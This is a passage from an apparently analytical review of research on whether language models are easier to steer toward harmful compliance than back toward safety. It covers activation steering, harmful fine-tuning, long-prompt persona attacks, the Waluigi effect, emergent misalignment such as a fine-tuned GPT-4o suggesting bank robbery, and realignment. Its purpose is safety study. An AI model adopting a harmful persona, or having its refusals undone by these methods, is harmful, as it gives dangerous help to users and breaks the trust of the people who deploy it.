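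Reversing the original vectors gives a rough test of symmetry. In the Qwen models, steering away from the same traits mostly lowered harmful compliance. In the Llama model, steering in either direction raised it under several attacks, as would be expected if that model's refusal is easily disrupted. But its harmful compliance was only 1.5% before steering, so it had almost no room to fall.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that even random changes to activations raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt.

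### The safety basin

Small random changes to the weights, however, harmed safety less than general ability. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four released assistants step by step in random directions and tested the models on 80 harmful requests. Each model stayed about as safe as before near its original weights, in a region they call a safety basin, but its safety dropped abruptly beyond a certain distance. General ability had no such flat region and declined gradually as the changes grew.

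Peng and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no typical refusal phrase. This measure is crude, since a model too damaged to write sensibly would also stop refusing, but they report that the text was still fluent where the rate of harmful answers was high. The basin also appeared with other safety datasets and scoring methods, and it was wider in a larger model.

The basin is compatible with a narrow safety region, because a random direction among billions of weights will almost always miss a small set of sensitive ones. It does rule out the claim that almost any disturbance damages refusal. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that removing a chosen 3% of the weights damaged refusal more than removing a random 3%. Activations have only a few thousand dimensions, so a random change to them overlaps more with any given direction, which may be why random steering did some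 harm.

Fine-tuning can quickly move a model out of the basin because it shifts the weights in a particular direction. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.2% to 95.4% on a list of 520 requests. When Peng and colleagues mixed in 100 safe examples, the rate stayed at 0.2% and the model remained inside the basin. Qi and colleagues also used an equal mixture to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it still complied with 23.0% of harmful requests. The two experiments differed in scoring and training, but the Llama result shows that harmful examples don't always outweigh an equal number of safe ones.

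Small random changes to a model's weights can also help it resist attacks. When Peng and colleagues slightly altered a model's weights in this way, some prompts designed to make that specific model comply stopped working, although only a handful of such prompts had worked on Llama-2 before the change. Compliance from these prompts was more fragile than the model's ordinary refusals. Compliance produced by fine-tuning could be more robust, and applying the same random changes to a harmful fine-tuned model would show whether it sits in a basin of its own.

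## The view that a model infers from its context which character to play

A fourth explanation starts from pretraining. Many kinds of people wrote the text a model trains on, and to predict that text well, the model has to work out from the words so far who is speaking. The helpful assistant would then be one of many characters the model can produce, and a few harmful examples would be strong evidence that the speaker is someone else. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the current form of this view, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.

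### A model as a mixture of good and bad

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned a version of this idea into mathematics. Their framework, behaviour expectation bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. They then write the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

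P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, according to how probable each component makes it:

odds of bad to good = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

A prompt that the bad component would readily produce, and the good one hardly ever, therefore shifts the model toward bad behaviour. If each sentence of the prompt adds β to the logarithm of the odds, it multiplies the odds by e^β. The main theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to bring the model's average score within ε of the bad component's level:

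n = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The weight α appears only inside a logarithm. In tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences when ln(1/α) is 18 and 6.7 when it is 30. Making the bad component about 160,000 times rarer therefore adds only 2.4 sentences.

The theorem shows that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour with a nonzero probability, but only under two further assumptions that summaries often leave out. The bad component must keep a negative average score whatever the prompt, and the two components must stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence of bad text still adds at least β on average. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, regardless of what came before, has a nonzero probability of harm that no prompt could raise. The theorem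 doesn't cover this case because the model has no component that is reliably bad.

Three extensions apply the same reasoning to common defences. A fixed prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Choosing the best of n answers adds only a term in ln n to the required length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so a user needs more text to overcome them.

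The theorem also holds with "good" and "bad" swapped, so under the mirror-image assumptions, a long enough run of good text will draw good behaviour from a bad model with a small good component. The two directions could still need different amounts of text, because β is based on KL divergence, which can change when the two distributions are swapped. Text from the bad component might distinguish the two components faster or more slowly than text from the good component does.

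The experiments covered only the harmful direction. Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. Text from this copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values implied, and an encouraging prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. In the base model, the estimate of β was a fifth as large. The researchers therefore conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to elicit.

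Some invented numbers show how the two effects could cancel. With a weight of 10% and a β of 1, a model needs 2.2 sentences of bad text to reach even odds. With a weight of one in a million and a β of 5, it needs 2.8. The 100,000-fold drop in the weight would add about half a sentence of protection. A sharper boundary between the components could equally make good behaviour easier to recover in a model that has started behaving badly, but nobody measured whether it does.

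### The price of learning from context

Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that models remain vulnerable to harmful prompts because those prompts exploit the same ability that makes models useful. In-context learning lets a model infer a translation task from a few translated sentences, and it also lets the model infer from a few harmful answers that it should give more of them. A model that ignored its context would be safe from such prompts but nearly useless, since it couldn't pick up a task from examples either. Millière draws on research suggesting that in-context learning works like temporary fine-tuning inside the network, though most of that research used toy models. If the comparison holds, a prompt can undo safety training for much the same reason that harmful fine-tuning can. Asking for a particular persona may be a shortcut to the same result.

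According to this argument, developers can't remove the weakness without making the models less useful, and longer context windows make the weakness worse because they allow longer attacks. But as Millière points out, they also allow longer safety instructions. The argument therefore explains why prompts can change a model's behavior a lot, but not why they should push it further toward harm than away from it. It also leaves open whether training could teach a model to follow examples of translation closely while mostly ignoring examples of harm.

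There is good evidence that prompts act on behaviour roughly as Bayes' rule would suggest. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes on a persona:

log-odds of the persona = b + a × m + g × N^(1−c)

Here b is the starting belief, m is the strength of a steering vector, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers fitted a, b, g and c to the model's yes-or-no answers to statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Across five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average.

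The model needed more examples to adopt a persona when steered against it, and fewer when steered toward it. More ordinary traits, including an interest in science, followed the same pattern, so the equation has no separate term for harm. A harmful persona just starts with a lower b. The exponent also means that later examples add less than earlier ones, so the constant β that Wolf and colleagues assume overstates the effect of long prompts.

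### Why villains might be easier to summon than heroes

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. This claim offers a reason why the evidence about which character to play might favour harm. The effect is named after Waluigi, the scheming counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Nardo gives three reasons for it. Rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but reversing its traits takes little more. Stories that have a hero usually have a villain too.

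The second reason works equally well in reverse, because a detailed villain is also only a few changes away from a hero. The post gives a separate argument for why the shift toward harm would be easier. Good behaviour fits both characters, since a villain can act well for a while, but a single bad act nearly rules out the hero.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the odds of villain to hero start at 1 to 99. The villain misbehaves in 10% of lines and the hero in 0.1%. One bad line is a hundred times as likely from the villain, so it moves the odds to 100 to 99, or about even. A good line has a probability of 90% from the villain and 99.9% from the hero, so it multiplies the odds by only 0.90. Undoing the one bad line takes about 44 good ones:

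ln(100) / ln(0.999/0.90) ≈ 44

The KL divergences show the same imbalance, but it is smaller because most of the villain's lines are good too. On average, a line from the villain shifts the log-odds toward the villain by 0.37, while a line from the hero shifts them toward the hero by 0.10. By this measure, the villain reveals itself 3.7 times as fast as the hero.

The villain's mostly good behaviour also keeps the chance of a bad next line low. When the hero and the villain are about equally likely, that chance is only about 5%, up from 0.2% at the start. This villain has a clearly positive average score, so it wouldn't count as an ill-behaved component in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. A villain bad enough for the theorem would misbehave in most lines, so a good line would be stronger evidence of a hero.

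### Objections to the Waluigi argument

Nardo also conjectured that bad characters are attractors, states that a model eventually falls into and doesn't leave. Readers objected in the comments on Nardo's post that this ignores the evidence from good behaviour. In one reader's example, the hero always produces A, the villain produces A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds that the character is the hero. The chance of ever seeing a B therefore levels off at 50%, the chance that the character was a villain from the start. Seeing a B shifts the model's estimate more than seeing an A does, but a model that updates correctly doesn't drift toward the villain on average.

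Another reader replied that real models have a limited context window. If the window holds only the last ten letters, the villain's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear, after about 2,050 letters on average once ten A's fill the window. The model gets stuck as the villain only if the villain keeps producing B's after the first one. If it goes back to producing A's, the B eventually drops out of the window and no longer affects the model's predictions. Nardo agreed in substance that the change "isn't inevitable", conceding that a model can also settle into other states, such as repeating one word forever.

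The evidence in the post is also weak. It consists mainly of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, turned rude and did not turn polite again. These came from a list of the chatbot's bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often such a change happens or reverses. Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning rewards villains who pretend to be good and so fails to remove them. A critic answered that training strengthens only what influences the model's answers, so a hidden villain that never shows up in training gains nothing over an ordinary hero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) later tried to formalise the effect by treating a model as a combination of personas and examining how they change when someone constrains the whole, but a possible mechanism does not show that the effect is common.

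The argument also depends on whether the character has a chance to do harm. A villain has little reason to misbehave in small talk, so good lines there are weak evidence that the character is a hero. Responses to harmful requests are stronger evidence. Suppose the villain refuses 10% of such requests and the hero refuses 99.9%. One harmful answer then multiplies the odds of the villain by 900, while one refusal multiplies the odds of the hero by about ten. Three refusals are therefore enough to offset one harmful answer, compared with the 44 good lines needed before. If the villain refused only 0.1% of the time, one refusal would be enough. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that a short opening apology nearly eliminated a Llama base model's harmful compliance.

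### Bad advice and bad characters

Better evidence that models generalise by character comes from emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

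The character view explains this because someone who deliberately gives dangerous car advice is probably malicious in other ways too. Marks and colleagues cite another result that fits. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly harmful, presumably because writing it now suggests obedience rather than malice. But the request also makes the code easier to predict, so the explanation may just be that training changes the weights less.

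Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and picked out the features that had become more active. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm and satire, so the character isn't always a villain in the ordinary sense.

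Two of their results are evidence against the Waluigi argument. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one. In similar experiments with reinforcement learning, the models without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. If training a model to be good made its opposite easier to bring out, the safety-trained models should have become more misaligned. The comparison isn't perfect, since the models without safety training had still learned to be helpful assistants.

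The other result concerns mixed data. At the rates in the worked example, one bad line cancels out about 44 good ones, so one bad line among 19 good ones would multiply the odds of a villain by about 14. Thousands of examples with 5% bad ones should then make the model almost certain that it is playing a villain. In the experiment, 5% bad data made the toxic persona feature more active, but the misalignment score stayed at zero. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so bad examples counted for far less against good ones than they do in the worked example.

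### Steering the villain in both directions

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this work on four open models and steered individual features in both directions. They asked each of eight open-ended questions 30 times and had another model judge the answers. The table compares the results of fine-tuning a model on subtly harmful medical advice, strengthening a single feature in an aligned model, and steering the fine-tuned model back toward alignment by strengthening a feature that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

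| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Aligned model, steered toward harm | Misaligned model, steered back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 24.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 16.3% | 2.5% |

The features used to steer models back toward aligned behavior included one in Llama for claims about being an assistant and one in Qwen for safety warnings. Weakening a harmful feature also reduced misalignment in some models, to close to 1% in Gemma 2. Steering with features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so the results don't come from disturbing the network in general.

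A single feature was therefore enough to move these models most of the way in either direction. We can't tell from the figures which direction is easier, because the features and steering strengths differed, and the misaligned models still gave acceptable answers most of the time. But nothing in the figures suggests that a villainous character is hard to remove once a model has adopted it. The fine-tuning results don't suggest this either, since Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign GPT-4o.

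To find out where the harmful features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation, often from blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. The models' training data are secret, so the researchers used an open collection that probably resembles them. The search shows what the features respond to, which may not be what created them.

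Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and turned them into questions and answers, the highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, the rate reached 10.4% with little incoherence. Stories about villains may teach a model what a villain is like without providing evidence that the assistant is one. That would also explain why assistants pretrained on so much fiction don't all behave like villains.

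The Waluigi argument depends on villains passing for heroes much more often than heroes turn out to have done wrong in the stories in the training data. Nobody seems to have counted these stories, and developers could change the balance in any case. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it better.

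### A changed character or a damaged one

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as changing which character it plays. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different personas, before and after training on insecure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Across four models, a measure of how consistently each persona answered the same question fell by 75% on average. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

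This kind of damage could make a harmful shift harder to reverse than to cause, because evidence for a better character would have less effect on a model that no longer represents its characters clearly. But training on secure code did much of the same damage, raising the share of extreme answers from GPT-4o to 48% and lowering consistency by 60% on average. Most of the lost consistency therefore seems to come from this sort of fine-tuning, whether or not the examples are harmful.

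## The view that the difference comes from starting points and one-sided tests

In the fifth explanation, the difference comes from the experiments rather than the models. Safety-trained assistants have little room to become safer, and researchers search hard for harmful outputs but seldom for safe ones. These two facts could make models look easier to push toward harm than away from it, even if equal pushes in either direction had equal effects.

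### Success and movement can give opposite answers

A very small experiment shows the problem. In *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, Jemley (2026) trained a network of about 30 million weights with a built-in control for sentiment. The network had to finish "The movie was" with "good" or "bad". With the control at neutral, it gave "good" a probability of 91.4% and "bad" 3.3%. The positive setting raised "good" to 98.0%, and the negative setting raised "bad" to 88.1%.

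"Good" was the easier target by success rate, at 98.0% compared with 88.1% for "bad". But "bad" was much easier by movement, because it gained 84.8 percentage points while "good" gained only 6.6. "Good" was already 28 times as likely as "bad" at neutral. The positive setting made "good" 490 times as likely as "bad", and the negative setting made "bad" about 440 times as likely as "good". The two settings therefore ended up almost equally far from even odds, and nearly all the difference in movement came from where the network started.

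Jemley trained the control to reach both targets, so this result isn't evidence about safety. But studies of harmful fine-tuning usually report how far the model moved, which makes harm look easier to reach when the model starts out safe. Studies of detoxification can instead report whether the model reached the target, which makes safety look easier to reach because the model was already safe at the start.

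### Searching in one direction

Searching for the worst result adds a second distortion. Suppose a researcher tries 40 training configurations that on average have no effect on safety. Each shifts the log-odds of compliance by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The most harmful of the 40 will on average raise the log-odds by about 2.16. A model that complied with 10% of harmful requests would then comply with about 49%. The safest of the 40 would lower compliance to about 1.3%, but a researcher looking for attacks would have no reason to report it.

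Hossain and colleagues searched this way when they tested tampering. Their results are too extreme for luck alone to explain, but a worst case can't be compared with the average result of a defence that nobody optimised as hard.

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, point out that earlier work on steerability and on models' tendency to agree with users generally did not test matched pushes toward both options of the same choice. But several studies come close to doing so, and their results are much less one-sided than the attack results.

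### An index that starts from the baseline

Miehling and colleagues tested six assistants on 32 traits, including agreeableness, psychopathy and interest in art. They put one or more statements typical of a trait, or of its opposite, in the system prompt as principles for the model to follow. They then showed the model other statements and asked whether it would say them. They used the yes-or-no answers to estimate a profile, which is a probability distribution for how often the model shows the trait.

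Their steerability index compares this profile with two imaginary extremes. "Top" is the profile of a model that always answers in the trait's direction, and "bottom" is that of a model that never does. For a push toward the trait, the index is

index = [W(baseline, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(top, bottom)

For a push away from it, top and bottom swap places. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For profiles like these, it is close to the difference between their averages, so the index is roughly the change in the model's average score divided by the length of the whole scale.

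Llama-3-8B's average psychopathy score without steering was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one statement raised it to 0.635 and the opposite statement lowered it to 0.135, the indices would be 0.365 toward psychopathy and 0.135 away from it. The first index is 2.7 times the second, even though each statement moved the score exactly half of the available distance. In log-odds, the changes would be +1.55 and −0.86, so the push toward psychopathy would still be stronger, but by less than the indices suggest.

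The paper describes the index as relative to a model's capacity for steering, but the formula divides by the whole scale rather than by how far the model can still move in the direction of the push. A model that starts near one end therefore can't score highly toward that end. The index measures movement from the baseline but doesn't fully correct for where the baseline is.

Miehling and colleagues also published the baselines, so a rough correction is possible. The table covers four of the six models after a single steering statement. The headroom shares and log-odds changes are calculated from the averages.

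| Model | Average baseline | Index, toward / away from trait | Share of headroom used, toward / away | Log-odds change, toward / away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.22 / 0.56 | 88% / 75% | +2.3 / −2.5 |
| Granite-7B | 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 15% / 24% | +0.2 / −0.7 |
| Granite-13B | 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 43% / 21% | +0.7 / −0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.31 | 40% / 41% | +0.6 / −1.3 |

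The index shows that all four models were easier to push away from the traits than toward them, which matches the general tendency Miehling and colleagues report. Correcting for baselines removes or reverses this asymmetry in Llama-3-8B and Granite-13B. In Phi-3-mini it remains only in log-odds, and in Granite-7B it remains on both measures. The correction is crude because the baselines average all 32 traits, while the indices cover four groups of them. Still, much of the apparent asymmetry arose because these assistants already answered as if they had most of the listed traits.

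The results also don't distinguish pushes toward harm from pushes away from it, because "toward" means more of the named trait, whether that is kindness or psychopathy. The study does show how large an asymmetry headroom alone can produce.

### Asking a model to be fairer or more biased

Some older experiments pushed models in clearly better or worse directions. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues studied moral self-correction, in which a model gives less biased answers simply because the prompt asks it to. They concluded that the ability appears at about 22 billion parameters and depends on the amount of alignment training as well as on size.

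Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, repeated the test on smaller models and added the opposite instruction. They told the model either to make sure its answer was not biased and did not involve gender stereotypes, or to make sure it was biased and did involve them. In one task, the model chose a pronoun for a person in a given occupation, and only "they" counted as fair. In the other, it answered questions that gave too little information, and only an answer like "unknown" counted as fair.

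Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters became fairer when asked, so the size threshold was much lower than the earlier work had suggested. Asking for bias had less consistent effects. Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters became less fair on every task. The 13-billion-parameter version became much less fair about occupations, but fairer than its baseline on questions about religion and physical appearance. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, became fairer about occupations and less fair on the other two.

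Liu and colleagues emphasise the reasonable concern that none of the models reliably recognised and refused the unethical instruction. But the experiment's comparison between pushing models toward harm and pushing them away from it slightly favours safety. The request for fairness worked in all the models above the size threshold, while the request for bias backfired in two of them on some tasks.

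*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) found that such instructions help most when the model already ranks the correct answer first. A push toward safety may then only have to strengthen an existing preference. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that the improvement levels off when the instruction is repeated over successive rounds. They attribute this to falling uncertainty in the model, but a model with no room left to improve would level off in the same way.

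These prompts seem to act on the network much as steering vectors do. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested six models on four tasks and found that the prompts shifted activations in directions similar to those of steering vectors. When they extracted the shift a prompt caused and added it directly to the activations, it could change behaviour more than the prompt did. Two-way tests with steering vectors are therefore probably relevant to prompts.

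### The same vector forward and backward

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* has the best of these tests for comparing directions, because the model started near the middle of the scale. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B a role-play prompt that cast it as an amoral chatbot, followed by 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, it gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of them. They then steered it along the direction that separates its ordinary assistant state from its role-playing states.

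| Steering | Strength | Harmful assistance | Log-odds change | Change per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% | – | – |
| Toward the assistant | +0.75 | 22.9% | −1.26 | −1.68 |
| Away from the assistant | −0.50 | 57.7% | +0.27 | +0.53 |

The push toward safety was 1.5 times as strong as the push toward harm, but its effect in log-odds was almost five times as large. If the effect grows in proportion to strength, a push of 0.50 toward the assistant would have lowered harmful assistance by 20 percentage points, to about 31%, whereas the push toward harm raised it by less than 7 points. The rate had nearly equal room to rise or fall, and this model was about three times as easy to steer toward safety as toward harm.

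The role-play prompt may explain part of that result. It had already moved the model away from its assistant state, so steering it further in that direction may have added little, even though the compliance rate had plenty of room to rise. Without the prompt, the model would have started out safer, and the comparison could have come out differently.

The same study also found that the model's starting point inside the network, its ordinary state without any role-play, was nearer to the role-playing end in languages with less text on the web. The distance from that state to the states behind the most harmful answers was 0.080 of the typical activation size in widely used languages such as Italian and 0.057 in languages such as Swahili. The researchers suggest that a smaller push is therefore enough to make the model misbehave in the less widely used languages. The evidence for this is thin,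 because the averages come from only two or three languages each and their margins of error overlap.

### A 77-point gap in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing one token after another. In *DLM-SWAI*, An and Han (2026) steered two such models with a table that scores every token by how typical it is of toxic or non-toxic text. Adding the scores to the model's logits makes one kind of text more likely. Because there are only two classes, the toxic table is the non-toxic table with its signs reversed, so the pushes toward toxic and non-toxic text are very closely matched.

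On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the method produced non-toxic text 92.5% of the time when that was the aim, and toxic text only 15.4% of the time when that was. An and Han conclude that the models strongly resist toxic continuations. But a model that steering didn't affect at all could show nearly the same gap in success rates. If it wrote toxic text 12% of the time whatever the aim, it would succeed at non-toxic text 88% of the time and at toxic text 12%, a gap of 76 percentage points, compared with the measured gap of 77.

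The 12% figure is an estimate, because the paper doesn't report toxicity without steering. It comes from a steering vector that An and Han tested for comparison, which hardly affected toxicity. The average toxicity score was 0.201 with the vector aimed at non-toxic text and 0.184 with it aimed at toxic text, a slight change in the wrong direction. The share of toxic texts was 20.0% in the first case and 3.5% in the second, which average about 12%. If steering had no effect, a 20.0% baseline would still produce a gap of 60 points, and a 3.5% baseline a gap of 93 points. Most of the reported asymmetry, and possibly all of it, therefore seems to come from the baseline.

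The average toxicity scores better show how far each push moved the models. If the unsteered score was about 0.19, the token table lowered and raised it by about 0.05, while prompting lowered it by 0.07, to 0.124, and raised it by 0.20, to 0.393. So the token table had about equal effects in both directions and prompting moved the models further toward toxicity, the opposite of what the success rates suggest. But the score had four times as much room to rise as to fall, so the prompting result isn't clear evidence that pushing toward toxicity was easier either.

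*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing a harmful and a beneficial behaviour that start at nearly the same rate. The study steered models' tendency to follow their peers on science questions, which is harmful when the peers are wrong and beneficial when they are right. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the starting rates were 96% and 98%. Mild steering changed the two rates by amounts that differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Strong steering against conformity reduced the harmful kind more, to 35% of its starting rate, while the beneficial kind fell to 69% of its own.

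### Are bad traits easier to amplify?

Other evidence does suggest that harmful traits are special. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used steering vectors to amplify 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from speaking like a pirate to seeking power, and compared the results with telling the model to play the part. Misaligned traits were among those where steering outperformed prompting the most. For hallucination, steering scored more than 60 points higher on a 100-point scale. Bas and Novak infer that models represent such failures in a distinct form that an attacker with access to the activations could easily amplify.

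Steering's advantage over prompting is much smaller when averaged over whole categories. On misaligned behaviours, steering scored 71.3 and prompting the same model scored 69.4. Steering helped slightly more on ordinary personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, where the scores were 90.8 and 87.9. Misaligned behaviours also peaked at a lower level than some other categories and faded sooner as steering became stronger.

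Steering also produced much worse answers than prompting. Across all 50 behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted answers. A judge could easily mistake some of these rambling answers for hallucination. More importantly, the experiment only amplified traits. It shows that this method easily increases misalignment and several other dispositions, but a test of asymmetry would also have to reverse the vectors and measure how easily misalignment falls.

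When researchers ask models to play full villains instead of showing single traits, harm looks like the harder direction. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), models played characters at several levels of morality, and their portrayals became steadily less faithful as the characters became less moral. Faithfulness dropped most at the step to selfish characters, and deceit and manipulation were among the hardest traits to portray. Models with more safety training did disproportionately badly. This test again measures how closely a model matches the target rather than how far it moved. An assistant already resembles a moral character and starts far from a villain, so it could move further when playing the villain and still give a less faithful portrayal.

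### Asymmetry without an initial preference

If starting points explained everything, a model with no initial preference should respond equally to equal pushes in opposite directions. Blandfort and colleagues tested this in their audit with moral choices, such as whether to save a number of young people or a number of old ones. They asked each question without a cue, then with a cue favouring one group, then with the same cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a statement of the user's preference or a survey result. They tested models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning.

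Steerability toward a group is the log-odds of choosing that group with a cue in its favour minus the log-odds without a cue. In the paper's worked example, a model chooses the young 60% of the time without a cue. A cue for the young raises this to 80%, a change of 0.98 in log-odds. A cue for the old raises their share from 40% to 45%, a change of 0.20. The asymmetry is the difference between these two changes, 0.78.

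Adding a cue changed the choices by 15.0 percentage points on average. Blandfort and colleagues then looked at the cases in which the choice without a cue was not detectably different from 50–50. The cue's effects in the two directions differed significantly in 44.4% of these cases, or 43.0% after correcting for the large number of tests. On a second set of questions, about stereotypes, the corresponding figures were 39.3% and 28.6%. Chance alone would produce about 5% before correction. Each case rests on hundreds of answers, so some of the significant differences may be small, but headroom can't explain them because the models had equal room to move in both directions.

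Some cues shifted choices in the opposite direction. In a small follow-up on emergency care, GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose between patients who arrived by private ambulance and patients who came on foot from a bus station. It favoured the bus station patients 47% of the time with no cue, 81% when the prompt said the chief of emergency medicine preferred them, and 88% when it said the chief preferred the ambulance patients. Written reasoning from the main experiment suggests an explanation, because models often objected to a cue as unfair and then overcorrected. In the main triage test, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue.

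Across 1,498 cases, a model's initial preference also explained only about 16% of the variation in the size of the difference between directions. This figure doesn't measure how much starting points matter in ordinary attack studies, because using log-odds already removes much of the effect of headroom. Most of the variation that remains after using log-odds comes from something other than the initial preference.

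The remaining difference has no consistent direction, however. Models with a preference tended to be easier to push further toward it in the triage test, but away from it on the stereotype questions. The clearest case came from unflattering questions about rich and poor people, such as who had done something wrong. Without a cue, the models picked the poorer person 68% of the time. A cue pointing to richer people lowered this to 49%, while a cue pointing to poorer people raised it only to 71%. In log-odds, the cue against the stereotype had more than five times the effect of the cue toward it.

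## Is safety as easy to restore as to remove?

The five explanations make different predictions about a model that has lost its safety training. If pretraining outweighs all later training and leaves a model inclined to comply, harmful behaviour should return quickly and safe behaviour slowly. If a model easily goes back to any state it has held before, both should return quickly, and the shallow and narrow accounts predict the same. Several experiments bear on these predictions, and most of them study realignment, which is fine-tuning that restores safe behaviour in a model that has lost it.

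### One refusal after a hundred harmful examples

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could restore safety after removing it, which the early fine-tuning studies had not tried. They fine-tuned safety-trained assistants on 100 harmful examples, then trained each model for ten passes on a single request about bypassing security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the rates of harmful compliance on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues wrote for their 2023 study, and the log-odds changes calculated from those rates.

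| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal | Log-odds change, toward harm | Log-odds change, toward safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | +7.24 | no finite value |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | +5.36 | −5.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | +6.39 | −6.61 |

One refusal undid the effect of a hundred harmful examples and left all three models slightly safer than at the start. The Llama model gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests, so its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.9%.

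The repair also worked after training on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. In one variant, the harmful training data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer, and the repair produced almost exactly the same result. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten safe examples because the fine-tuning service requires at least ten. Harmful compliance had risen to 12.4% after training on database queries, and the ten examples brought it back to 0%. Scores for general knowledge and conversation hardly changed. Those tests would detect a model that refused everything, but they don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

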